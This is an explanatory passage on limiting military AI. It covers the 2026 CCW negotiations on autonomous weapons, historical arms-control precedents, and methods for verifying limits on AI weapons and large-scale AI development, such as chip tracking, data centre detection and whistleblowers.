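Governments may respond to these attacks by spreading out their computing. Ukraine keeps critical data in allied countries and runs much of its digital infrastructure on Amazon's network, so it can quickly move services after a strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Russia requires companies to store data within the country, and Yandex had concentrated its services in a few places. In the Gulf, Amazon said in September that it could not recover data held only at two of the damaged sites, but that most customers had resumed work elsewhere, Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* reports. A government that follows Ukraine's example will be safer from drones, and if it also disperses its AI research, that research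 will be harder for rivals to watch and sabotage.

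## Negotiating limits on AI weapons

States can also agree with their rivals to limit AI weapons, instead of threatening one another's data centres. Negotiators have to decide what to limit, whether to ban or regulate it, whether the rules will be binding, and which states need to take part. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

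### What makes a limit succeed

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a limit on a weapon has to be desirable and feasible. Governments find a limit desirable if the weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, or if they want to deny the weapon to rivals more than they want to keep it themselves. A limit is feasible if it is clear what it forbids, states can comply with it and check that others do, and enough of them take part.

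The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. It prohibits using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. Armies lost little, because lasers that measure distances or guide bombs stayed legal, even if they blinded someone by accident. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s against American opposition. In 1995 the United States dropped its opposition and cancelled a portable laser weapon of its own, days before diplomats adopted the protocol. The protocol has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale. But governments gave up a weapon their armies had hardly used, whereas several armies already depend on drones.

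The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited weapons that governments valued highly. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and accepted total tonnages in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Battleships took years to build in large shipyards, so rivals could count them, and the limits saved all five governments a lot of money for almost fifteen years.

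Navies then competed in cruisers, because the treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not the number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the cruisers of the three largest fleets. The ratio also became a grievance in Japan, whose planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At 70 per cent of American strength, Japan would have kept the American fleet below that threshold, at 1.43 times the size of its own, but it got 60 per cent, which put the American fleet above it, at 1.67 times. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and it was soon building battleships nearly twice the old maximum size.

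Limits on AI weapons could also shift competition to systems the limits don't cover. If governments banned drones that attack people without human approval, armies could use the same software to propose targets and have a soldier press a button to approve them. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn et al., 2025) warns that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons can overlook decision-support systems, even where these greatly increase civilian deaths.

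### Choosing what to limit

| What to limit | Example of a rule | Why rivals might accept it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | No drone may attack human beings on its own | Many people find such weapons abhorrent, and tanks and missiles remain legal targets | A software change could turn a drone that hunts vehicles into one that hunts people |
| Unpredictable systems | No weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate | Commanders don't want weapons that might hit their own troops | States disagree about how predictable is predictable enough |
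| Numbers | No more than 10,000 autonomous drones each | A cap holds down the cost of competing | Autonomous and piloted drones can look identical |
| Places | No autonomous attacks in cities or near a border | Operators can program boundaries into a weapon | A violation may become visible only after an attack |

The clearest limit would be a ban on AI weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has argued for one since 2021. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons would not risk breaking the law, because they could attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Police forces and criminals might also acquire them. However, both armies in Ukraine use drones heavily against infantry, so a ban would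 require each to give up a weapon it might want very soon.

Governments would more easily agree to ban unpredictable systems, but mainly because each could decide that its own weapons were predictable. Caps on numbers worked for battleships and would probably work for large uncrewed warships, but not for cheap drones that factories make by the million. Limits on where weapons can be deployed suit neighbours who both fear an accidental clash. Two governments could agree to keep autonomous weapons 20 kilometres from their border without settling rules for the rest of the world.

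### Bans and regulations, clause by clause

Most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons have two tiers, banning some weapons and setting conditions on the use of the rest. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) worked on such a text from 2024 to 2026 and adopted a version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text sets out elements for a possible instrument and is not legally binding.

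The experts first had to define the weapons they were discussing. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) quotes a version of the definition by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair recorded on the last day that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with an autonomous mode would therefore count even if its crew normally flew it by hand. The laser protocol, by contrast, covers only lasers designed to blind. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. An officer who sends a drone against a particular column of tanks has selected the target, whereas a drone told to attack any tank it finds selects the target itself.

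The main clauses in the drafts and proposals were these:

1. *Unpredictable effects (ban).* The July 2026 draft prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack users could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.
2. *Attacks on civilians (ban).* The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, prohibited using autonomous weapons against civilians or civilian objects, which the law forbids with any weapon.
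3. *Manufacture and transfer (ban).* The December draft also told states not to make, stockpile or transfer weapons that could not be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures.
4. *Targeting people (ban).* The July draft had no such clause. The ICRC proposed a ban on developing or using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.
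5. *Kinds of target (regulation).* Earlier drafts allowed attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The July draft dropped this restriction. The ICRC wanted it back because other targets can change their status. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.
6. *Human judgement and control (regulation).* People have to exercise enough of both to comply with the law.
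7. *Testing and review (regulation).* The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for weapons that are adequately predictable and reliable. A later draft also covered legal reviews.
8. *Accountability (regulation).* States and individuals remain responsible for what the weapons do.

The chair deleted the third clause the day before the group finished. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that session, he explains that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. The deletion matters for an arms build-up because a rule that covers only use lets states keep stockpiling weapons. The laser protocol also does not restrict possession, but it prohibits transfers.

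Applying the seventh clause strictly would require a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than 1 target in 100, testers need about 299 trials in a row without a mistake, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is roughly 0.05. The result holds only for conditions like those of the test, and a software update could make it out of date. France regretted that the adopted text did not cover reviews of modified systems or specify what tests should involve.

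Other governments were unhappy with the final changes too. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflected only obligations a state already had. On that reading, states have agreed on a useful description of autonomous weapons and existing law, but very little new restraint.

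### What human control would require of an operator

A weapon can be under human control without a person steering it or approving each shot. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, and Türkiye rejects any requirement for constant direct control. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the expert group's earlier report gave practical measures for states, which should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of each operation, and train the people involved.

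Before launching an autonomous drone, an operator would therefore have to choose what it may attack, where, and for how long. He would also need to know how well it recognises those targets in that day's weather and the local terrain, and which civilians are likely to be there. If the situation changed, he might have to call the drone back.

Limiting the area an AI weapon covers and how long it operates can reduce mistakes even if its software stays the same. Suppose two civilian vehicles cross each square kilometre of a battlefield every hour, and a drone mistakes 1 in 100 of them for a military vehicle.

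- If the drone searches 1 square kilometre for 15 minutes, it meets 0.5 civilian vehicles on average, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.005.
- If it searches 20 square kilometres for 2 hours, it meets 80, and the expected number is 0.8. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 per cent.

An officer who sets narrower limits on a drone controls the attack much more closely, even though the drone still fires without further approval. An operator who approves every shot, however, may have very little control. If he supervises 30 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, he has 20 seconds for each decision.

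It is doubtful how much of this the adopted text requires. Panama said the text lacks practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and France said the text places no limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Without such limits, a drone could expand the area its operator had set. The United States was more satisfied, and called the paragraphs on control and judgement "critical advances in our collective thinking".

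### The vote and the conference of November 2026

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations on an instrument by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

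Support has hardly grown since December 2024, when 166 states voted for an earlier resolution in the full Assembly. The 2024 resolution provided only for informal consultations because the United States and a few others vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty talks, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains. The 2025 resolution by the UN General Assembly went further and asked CCW members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations".

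The CCW's members met from 16 to 21 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, Khaama Press reports, citing Reuters.

The conference gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the group will work on an instrument on applying and implementing the law of war in relation to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend whether members should make the instrument a binding protocol to the CCW or give it another legal form. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer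 robots' pact*, the conference president told reporters that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". English-language reports also give the word as "elaborate".

The subject of the mandate matters as much as its verb. Rules on testing and human control clearly fit in an instrument about applying existing law. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would go further than existing law, so its supporters may have to fit it under "other possible measures".

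### Where the main states stand

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully applies, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. In November Russia held up the conference on its first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Part of its aim may have been to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine, as AFP reported before the meeting.

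The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. It also asked for more meeting time, legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. This process would produce more detailed guidance, but the United States could ignore it. Israel said less in public but also opposed binding rules and voted against the October resolution.

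China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, but it has not specified those conditions. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations says China deliberately maintains this ambiguity. China loses nothing by this position while Russia and the United States block a treaty, so its intentions would become clear only if a treaty had a realistic chance of being agreed.

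India supports the September text but wants more time to deliberate. It warned against stigmatising the technology, slowing peaceful research or creating parallel rules in another forum, and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". The ICRC, by contrast, called the November outcome a missed opportunity and asked states to begin negotiations in 2027 on a binding instrument that would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people.

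These positions fit Scharre and Lamberth's criteria fairly well. Countries with large programmes value the weapons more and are less willing to accept limits. Yet France and Germany make advanced weapons and were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, so having an arms industry does not alone determine a country's position.

### Voluntary commitments

The United States has offered a voluntary alternative since February 2023, when it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to train operators, test their systems for well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but not China or Russia. The first version also promised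 human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States removed that promise when it revised the text in November 2023, but reached a separate understanding with China on the subject a year later.

The Netherlands and South Korea started another series of meetings in 2023, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first, in The Hague. In Seoul in 2024, 61 backed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

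Unlike the Geneva text, these commitments cover decision-support software as well as weapons. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) warns that states may be missing a chance to connect the two discussions. Voluntary rules are quick to write, and an army that adopts good testing rules benefits even if its enemy does not adopt them. But voluntary rules do little to reassure a government that fears its rival will race, because the rival can drop a promise without breaking the law. The American refusal in 2026 shows how much a change of administration can alter support for such rules within two years.

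### Objections to a treaty

The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so one objection to a new treaty is that existing law is enough. But existing law doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets on its own, and lawyers in different countries will give different answers. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches". The objection is stronger against the text of September 2026 than against a treaty in general. A treaty that only repeated existing law would add little, but one that banned autonomous weapons from attacking people, or limited them to targets that are military by nature, would rule out some attacks that a government could now defend as lawful.

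Ferguson expects rivals to cheat by hiding software and training data, and they probably could. How much this matters depends on what the cheater gains. A few hundred illegal drones would not decide a war between large armies, so a state with good air defences could accept the risk. Secretly enabling a million drones to operate without human approval would be far more dangerous. Governments should therefore accept unverified limits only where they could survive a violation, as they easily could have with blinding lasers.

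*Precise weapons may spare civilians.* A drone that hits one vehicle does less damage than an artillery barrage, and a machine does not fire out of panic or revenge. This is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, and the two-tier approach would leave many legal. However, a precise weapon can still select the wrong target. Better accuracy can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but cheaper weapons let an army make 300 strikes instead of 100. The number of wrongful strikes then rises from 10 to 15.

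The objection that a country leading in AI weapons gains nothing by stopping best explains the present deadlock. Russia, Israel and the United States, three of the five states that opposed the October resolution, are using or rapidly buying such weapons. But leaders have accepted limits before. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt any other navy, yet it accepted equality with Britain, partly because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. A country that leads in drones might make a similar choice if it expects others to copy them cheaply, or fears that armed groups will use them against its own troops, but it is unlikely to do so if it expects its lead to last. Moral appeals are unlikely to persuade the leaders without some concession they value, such as limits on weapons in which they are behind.

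### How to recognise a failing negotiation

Vague terms are an early sign that a limit may not change what armies do. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which most governments would say they already exercise. A negotiator can test such a phrase by describing one weapon and one attack, then asking whether lawyers from two rival states would agree on whether the rule allows the attack. If they would not, each army can carry on as before and claim to comply.

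A long list of supporters can hide the absence of major military powers. The number of states that supported negotiating on the basis of the Geneva text rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026, according to the peace organisation WILPF. By November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that wanted a treaty. The United States and Russia did not join them.

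Repeated mandates can also keep a process going without producing results. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported that the previous review conference, held that year, failed to agree on treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others were opposed, and only let the expert group continue. The conference instructed the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). The next mandate, in 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the latest is to elaborate the instrument itself. This is progress, but it amounts to a small change in the mandate's wording about every two or three years.

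The 2027 calendar will give some early evidence of whether members expect a treaty. The group met for only ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, and the American delegation said that a future mandate would almost certainly need more sessions. If the schedule stays the same and members leave legal form until the last week of 2028, they probably do not expect a treaty. It would be more encouraging if the deleted clause on manufacture returned or China said which conditions have to mature.

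### A treaty made outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty on AI weapons do not need to wait for Russia's consent. Human Rights Watch thinks a binding agreement is unlikely under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons because its members lack a common purpose and deadlines, decide by consensus and may exclude outsiders from meetings. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations by a vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A group of governments could also negotiate alone, as they did over landmines.

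Panama has suggested exploring a middle course, in which a majority of the CCW's members would use Article 8 to call a conference on a new protocol. A majority of the 128 members is 65, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 in August that were ready to negotiate. Russia couldn't block the conference, but it could still block the protocol if the conference followed the CCW's custom of deciding by consensus, as it probably would.

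A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could include the clauses that CCW members removed. It would bind the armies of the states that joined, and it could stop those states' companies from exporting prohibited weapons or parts made for them. If France and Germany joined, some weapons makers would have to change their products, and allies planning joint operations with either country would have to take the rules into account.

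A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks could not limit the forces of a state that stayed out. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban by dozens of countries that made no autonomous weapons would achieve little. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons supports their warning, since 122 states voted to adopt it but no nuclear-armed state has joined. South Korea and South Africa also fear that several forums would divide the effort, and Russia and the United States might use a rival treaty as an excuse to do less in Geneva.

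The countries in most danger would have the strongest reason to refuse a treaty limiting AI weapons. A neighbour of Russia that gave up autonomous weapons would limit its own defence without limiting the attacker. The treaty could avoid this by taking effect only once named powers had joined, but the 1996 nuclear test ban set this condition for 44 states and is still not in force. The naval treaty of 1936 offers a better model. After Japan left the talks, Britain, France and the United States kept limits on the size of their battleships but added an escalator clause that let them build larger ones if an outsider did. They used it in 1938. A similar clause would let exposed states join a treaty on AI weapons without disarming themselves, but a single large programme outside the treaty could release every member from the limits.

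## Checking that limits are kept

A government that limits its own AI weapons needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Today's methods could partly verify a limit on large-scale AI development, which needs thousands of specialised chips and buildings to house them, but could do very little to verify a limit on how autonomous a weapon is.

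### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Two drones may have the same airframe, camera and chip, but only one waits for a pilot's approval before attacking. The difference is in the software, which a technician can change with an update. Inspectors who examined every drone on a base would therefore know little about what those drones could do the next day. A state that had kept to agreed limits would also struggle to prove it, because it could show inspectors one version of the software but not that it had no other.

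Reading a weapon's code would also expose secrets. It could show how a drone recognises a tank, which disguises fool it and how it copes with jamming. A rival could use all of this in a war. If several weapons share the software, inspecting one might weaken them all.

Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, but AI has no equivalent, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Researchers examine the internal workings of neural networks to try to work out what the networks have learned, but Fujimoto and Benz think these methods are too immature to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

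### Transparency against security

Inspectors can also act as spies. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but not so much that its rival could use the information to defeat it. In some cases no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Their model describes a state that is considering whether to arm in secret. In a simplified version, let *a* be the chance that it acquires the new weapon within a given period, and *d* the chance that others detect the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. The weapon would bring a gain, *G*, and the attempt costs *k*. The agreement brings the state a benefit, *S*, which it loses once the others detect the attempt or see the weapon. The state keeps its promise if

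(*a* + *d*(1 − *a*)) × *S* ≥ *aG* − *k*.

Suppose that *G* is 100, *S* is 20 and *k* is 2. If the chance of quick success, *a*, is 0.1, the others need at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting the attempt. If *a* is 0.2, they need at least 87.5 per cent. Now suppose that inspections with more than a 60 per cent chance of detection would also show the rival how to win a war. The two states could still agree to limit the slower weapon (*a* = 0.1), but not the faster one (*a* = 0.2).

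Coe and Vaynman apply this reasoning to Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while the United States was encouraging his overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off. Their conclusion probably gives the inspections too much weight, since the United States had other motives, but the case shows that a state may refuse inspectors even when it has no banned weapons.

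Some limits can be checked without inspectors. Spies and newspapers could keep track of the battleships that the naval treaties limited. Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

### Telling military from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain which weapons are likely to pose this problem. They studied how easily outsiders can tell the military uses of 24 technologies from the civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many other secrets.

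Technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as one, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Neither side found a way to check that the other's spacecraft were harmless without exposing its own secrets.

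Vaynman and Volpe place today's drones in the dead zone and expect AI to fall there too. They judge that military and civilian production of nuclear material are hard to tell apart, but that the technology is narrowly used. The table also applies their two questions to warheads and data centres.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Prospects for checking a limit |
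|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | Yes, because they have no civilian use | Narrowly | Good, except that warheads are small and easy to hide |
| Plants that make nuclear material | Not without going inside | Narrowly | Fair, because inspectors learn little about other forces |
| Large AI data centres | They can see the building but not what its computers are doing | Very widely | Partial |
| AI weapons | Rarely | Very widely | Poor |

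A cap on large training runs partly avoids the problem with data centres. If it applies to every developer, inspectors only have to measure how much computing each one uses, whereas a rule against military AI would require them to find out what each model was for.

A technology can also move into or out of the dead zone. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the later agreement to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles. Both countries had begun to put them in underground silos, so the missiles no longer looked like space rockets. If the second explanation is right, armies could make AI weapons easier to check by building them differently. For example, a piloted drone might carry no chip powerful enough to select targets, but it would then lose the protection against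 jamming that such a chip provides.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibited developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it had no inspectors to check that members complied. It opened for signature in 1972, three years after the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

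The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and an organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it under cover of civilian medical research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

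Inspections might not have exposed the programme at once, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. But when American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw enough to become suspicious. Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too.

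A secret AI weapons programme would probably be easier to hide than Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because software can't leak from a building and kill people living nearby.

### Intrusive inspections under the INF treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles, because many were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s the Americans had therefore proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised they could not accept such inspections either, which would have exposed stealth technology and industrial secrets.

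The final Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty limited what inspectors could see. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans sought access to just one missile factory and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside but carried different warheads, and Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

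The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections continued until 2001, after which each side relied on its own intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. The inspections had worked well while they lasted, but the treaty gave the United States no effective way to make Russia give up the missile.

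A ban on a whole class of missile is also easier to check than a limit on autonomy. Under the INF treaty, finding a single SS-20 after the deadline would have proved a violation. Inspectors who find a drone in a warehouse can't tell from its presence whether it needs a pilot, and no detector can measure that.

### Tracking chips

Large-scale AI development leaves more physical evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared computing obeys the rules and that the state has no undeclared computing. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, not the small models in many drones.

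*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes looking for hidden computing by tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would record what the chip factories produce, count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. The inspections would show where the counted chips were, but not what they were computing.

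A state could evade the count by smuggling chips or failing to declare those it already had. If a country had 5 million advanced chips and inspectors missed only 2 per cent, the 100,000 uncounted chips would be enough for a very large project.

Chips could also report their own location, so that inspectors would not need to enter the building. A trusted server would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret digital key could make another device reply in its place. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that current chips are probably not secure against a determined state, and that owners could decline to install updates. Reliable remote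 checks will therefore probably need new chips, or an additional secure processor beside each old one.

### Finding data centres

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. The site's electricity use also limits how many chips it can run. If each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run at most 100,000 chips. Governments can already collect such evidence without anyone's permission, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

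According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, AI projects are probably easy to detect now because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but this could change. A developer could hide chips in an ordinary industrial building or divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips, since several such sites could be used together.

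One remedy would be to limit how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. They could still be used to answer users' questions, which takes little communication, but they could not efficiently join a much larger training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only minor changes to existing technology and does not require inspectors to read code. Inspectors would still need physical access to the machines.

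### Checking what the computers do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner to account for how the chips were used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that legitimate work used 6.5 million of them, 0.7 million remain unexplained. A banned training run that needed 3 million chip-hours would not fit into one month's unexplained hours, but it could be spread over five months, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours over time.

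Inspectors could confirm the owner's records by repeating a sample of the recorded work on a computer that both sides trusted. Devices attached to the cables could also record the data passing between chips, while sensors measured the chips' power use. A cheat would try to disguise banned work as permitted work, or forge records that still matched the results when inspectors repeated the work. Measuring power use alone would probably not expose this. Rivals would also find it hard to build a computer that neither could secretly control.

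These methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a secure device for existing chips in less than two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper drew on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review.

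Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of checks, three technical and three based on people. If each layer had a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation in a given month, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 74 per cent (1 − 0.8⁶). The chance would be lower if one weakness, such as a compromised chip supplier, affected several layers.

The checks could expose trade secrets, and a device that can shut down a rival's chips gives great power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would also help restrain an international authority.

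### Testing weapons and reading their logs

Inspectors could jam a drone's radio link to test whether it is autonomous. If the drone still finds and attacks a target, it can operate without a pilot. If it flies home, the test is inconclusive, because its owners may only have switched that function off.

Digital fingerprints would help a little. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of software, and almost any change to the software produces a different code. If a weapon has the same fingerprint as the version that inspectors tested, it almost certainly has the same software. But the state has to let inspectors read the fingerprint from the weapon itself, and it could have altered the equipment they read it through. The state could also keep another version of the software ready to install in wartime.

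Logs could show when a drone detected a target, when an operator approved the attack and when the drone fired. An approval half a second after the drone proposed the attack would suggest that the operator had hardly considered it. Such records could be useful after a disputed attack, especially if the drone sent a sealed copy to a neutral body as it flew. However, jamming would block the transmission, an army could edit any log it kept itself, and operational records would reveal a great deal to an enemy about how the army fights.

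Fujimoto and Benz think neither the diplomacy nor the tools of arms control are ready yet for the problems military AI will create. For now, friendly governments might use tests and logs to reassure each other, but enemies could not rely on them.

### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal violations that are hard to detect by inspecting machines. An AI project needs researchers, data centre operators, equipment suppliers and cooling technicians, any of whom might notice a violation. Inspectors could interview staff and compare their accounts, or offer protection to those who report cheating. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but are uncertain how well they would work. The same methods could apply to weapons, since somebody has to write the software that lets a drone attack by itself.

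*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that states will probably make such an agreement only if many people are worried about AI, in which case whistleblowers are likely. That seems reasonable for an open society, but it also matters how many people know about a secret violation. If each of 1,000 people had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 63 per cent. With 50 people, it would be less than 5 per cent. A government can also choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. Biopreparat had far more than 1,000 employees and still kept its secret for well over a decade.

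National intelligence services can help check that limits are kept by intercepting messages, running agents and hacking computers. Governments already use these methods, which don't require a rival's consent. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without revealing the source, and the accused state can call the evidence fabricated. An inspector's report would be more persuasive in a dispute.

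### How breakout time changes the odds

Even a reliable detection method is of little use if a violation can be completed before anyone detects it. Suppose that inspectors and spies together have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation each month. They would have about a 93 per cent chance of catching a violation that takes 12 months (1 − 0.8¹²), but only a 49 per cent chance of catching one that takes 3 months. The last column shows the monthly chance of detection needed to restore the 93 per cent figure.

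| Months needed to complete the violation | Chance of detection in time, at 20 per cent a month | Monthly chance needed for 93 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 93% | 20% |
| 6 | 74% | 36% |
| 3 | 49% | 59% |
| 1 | 20% | 93% |

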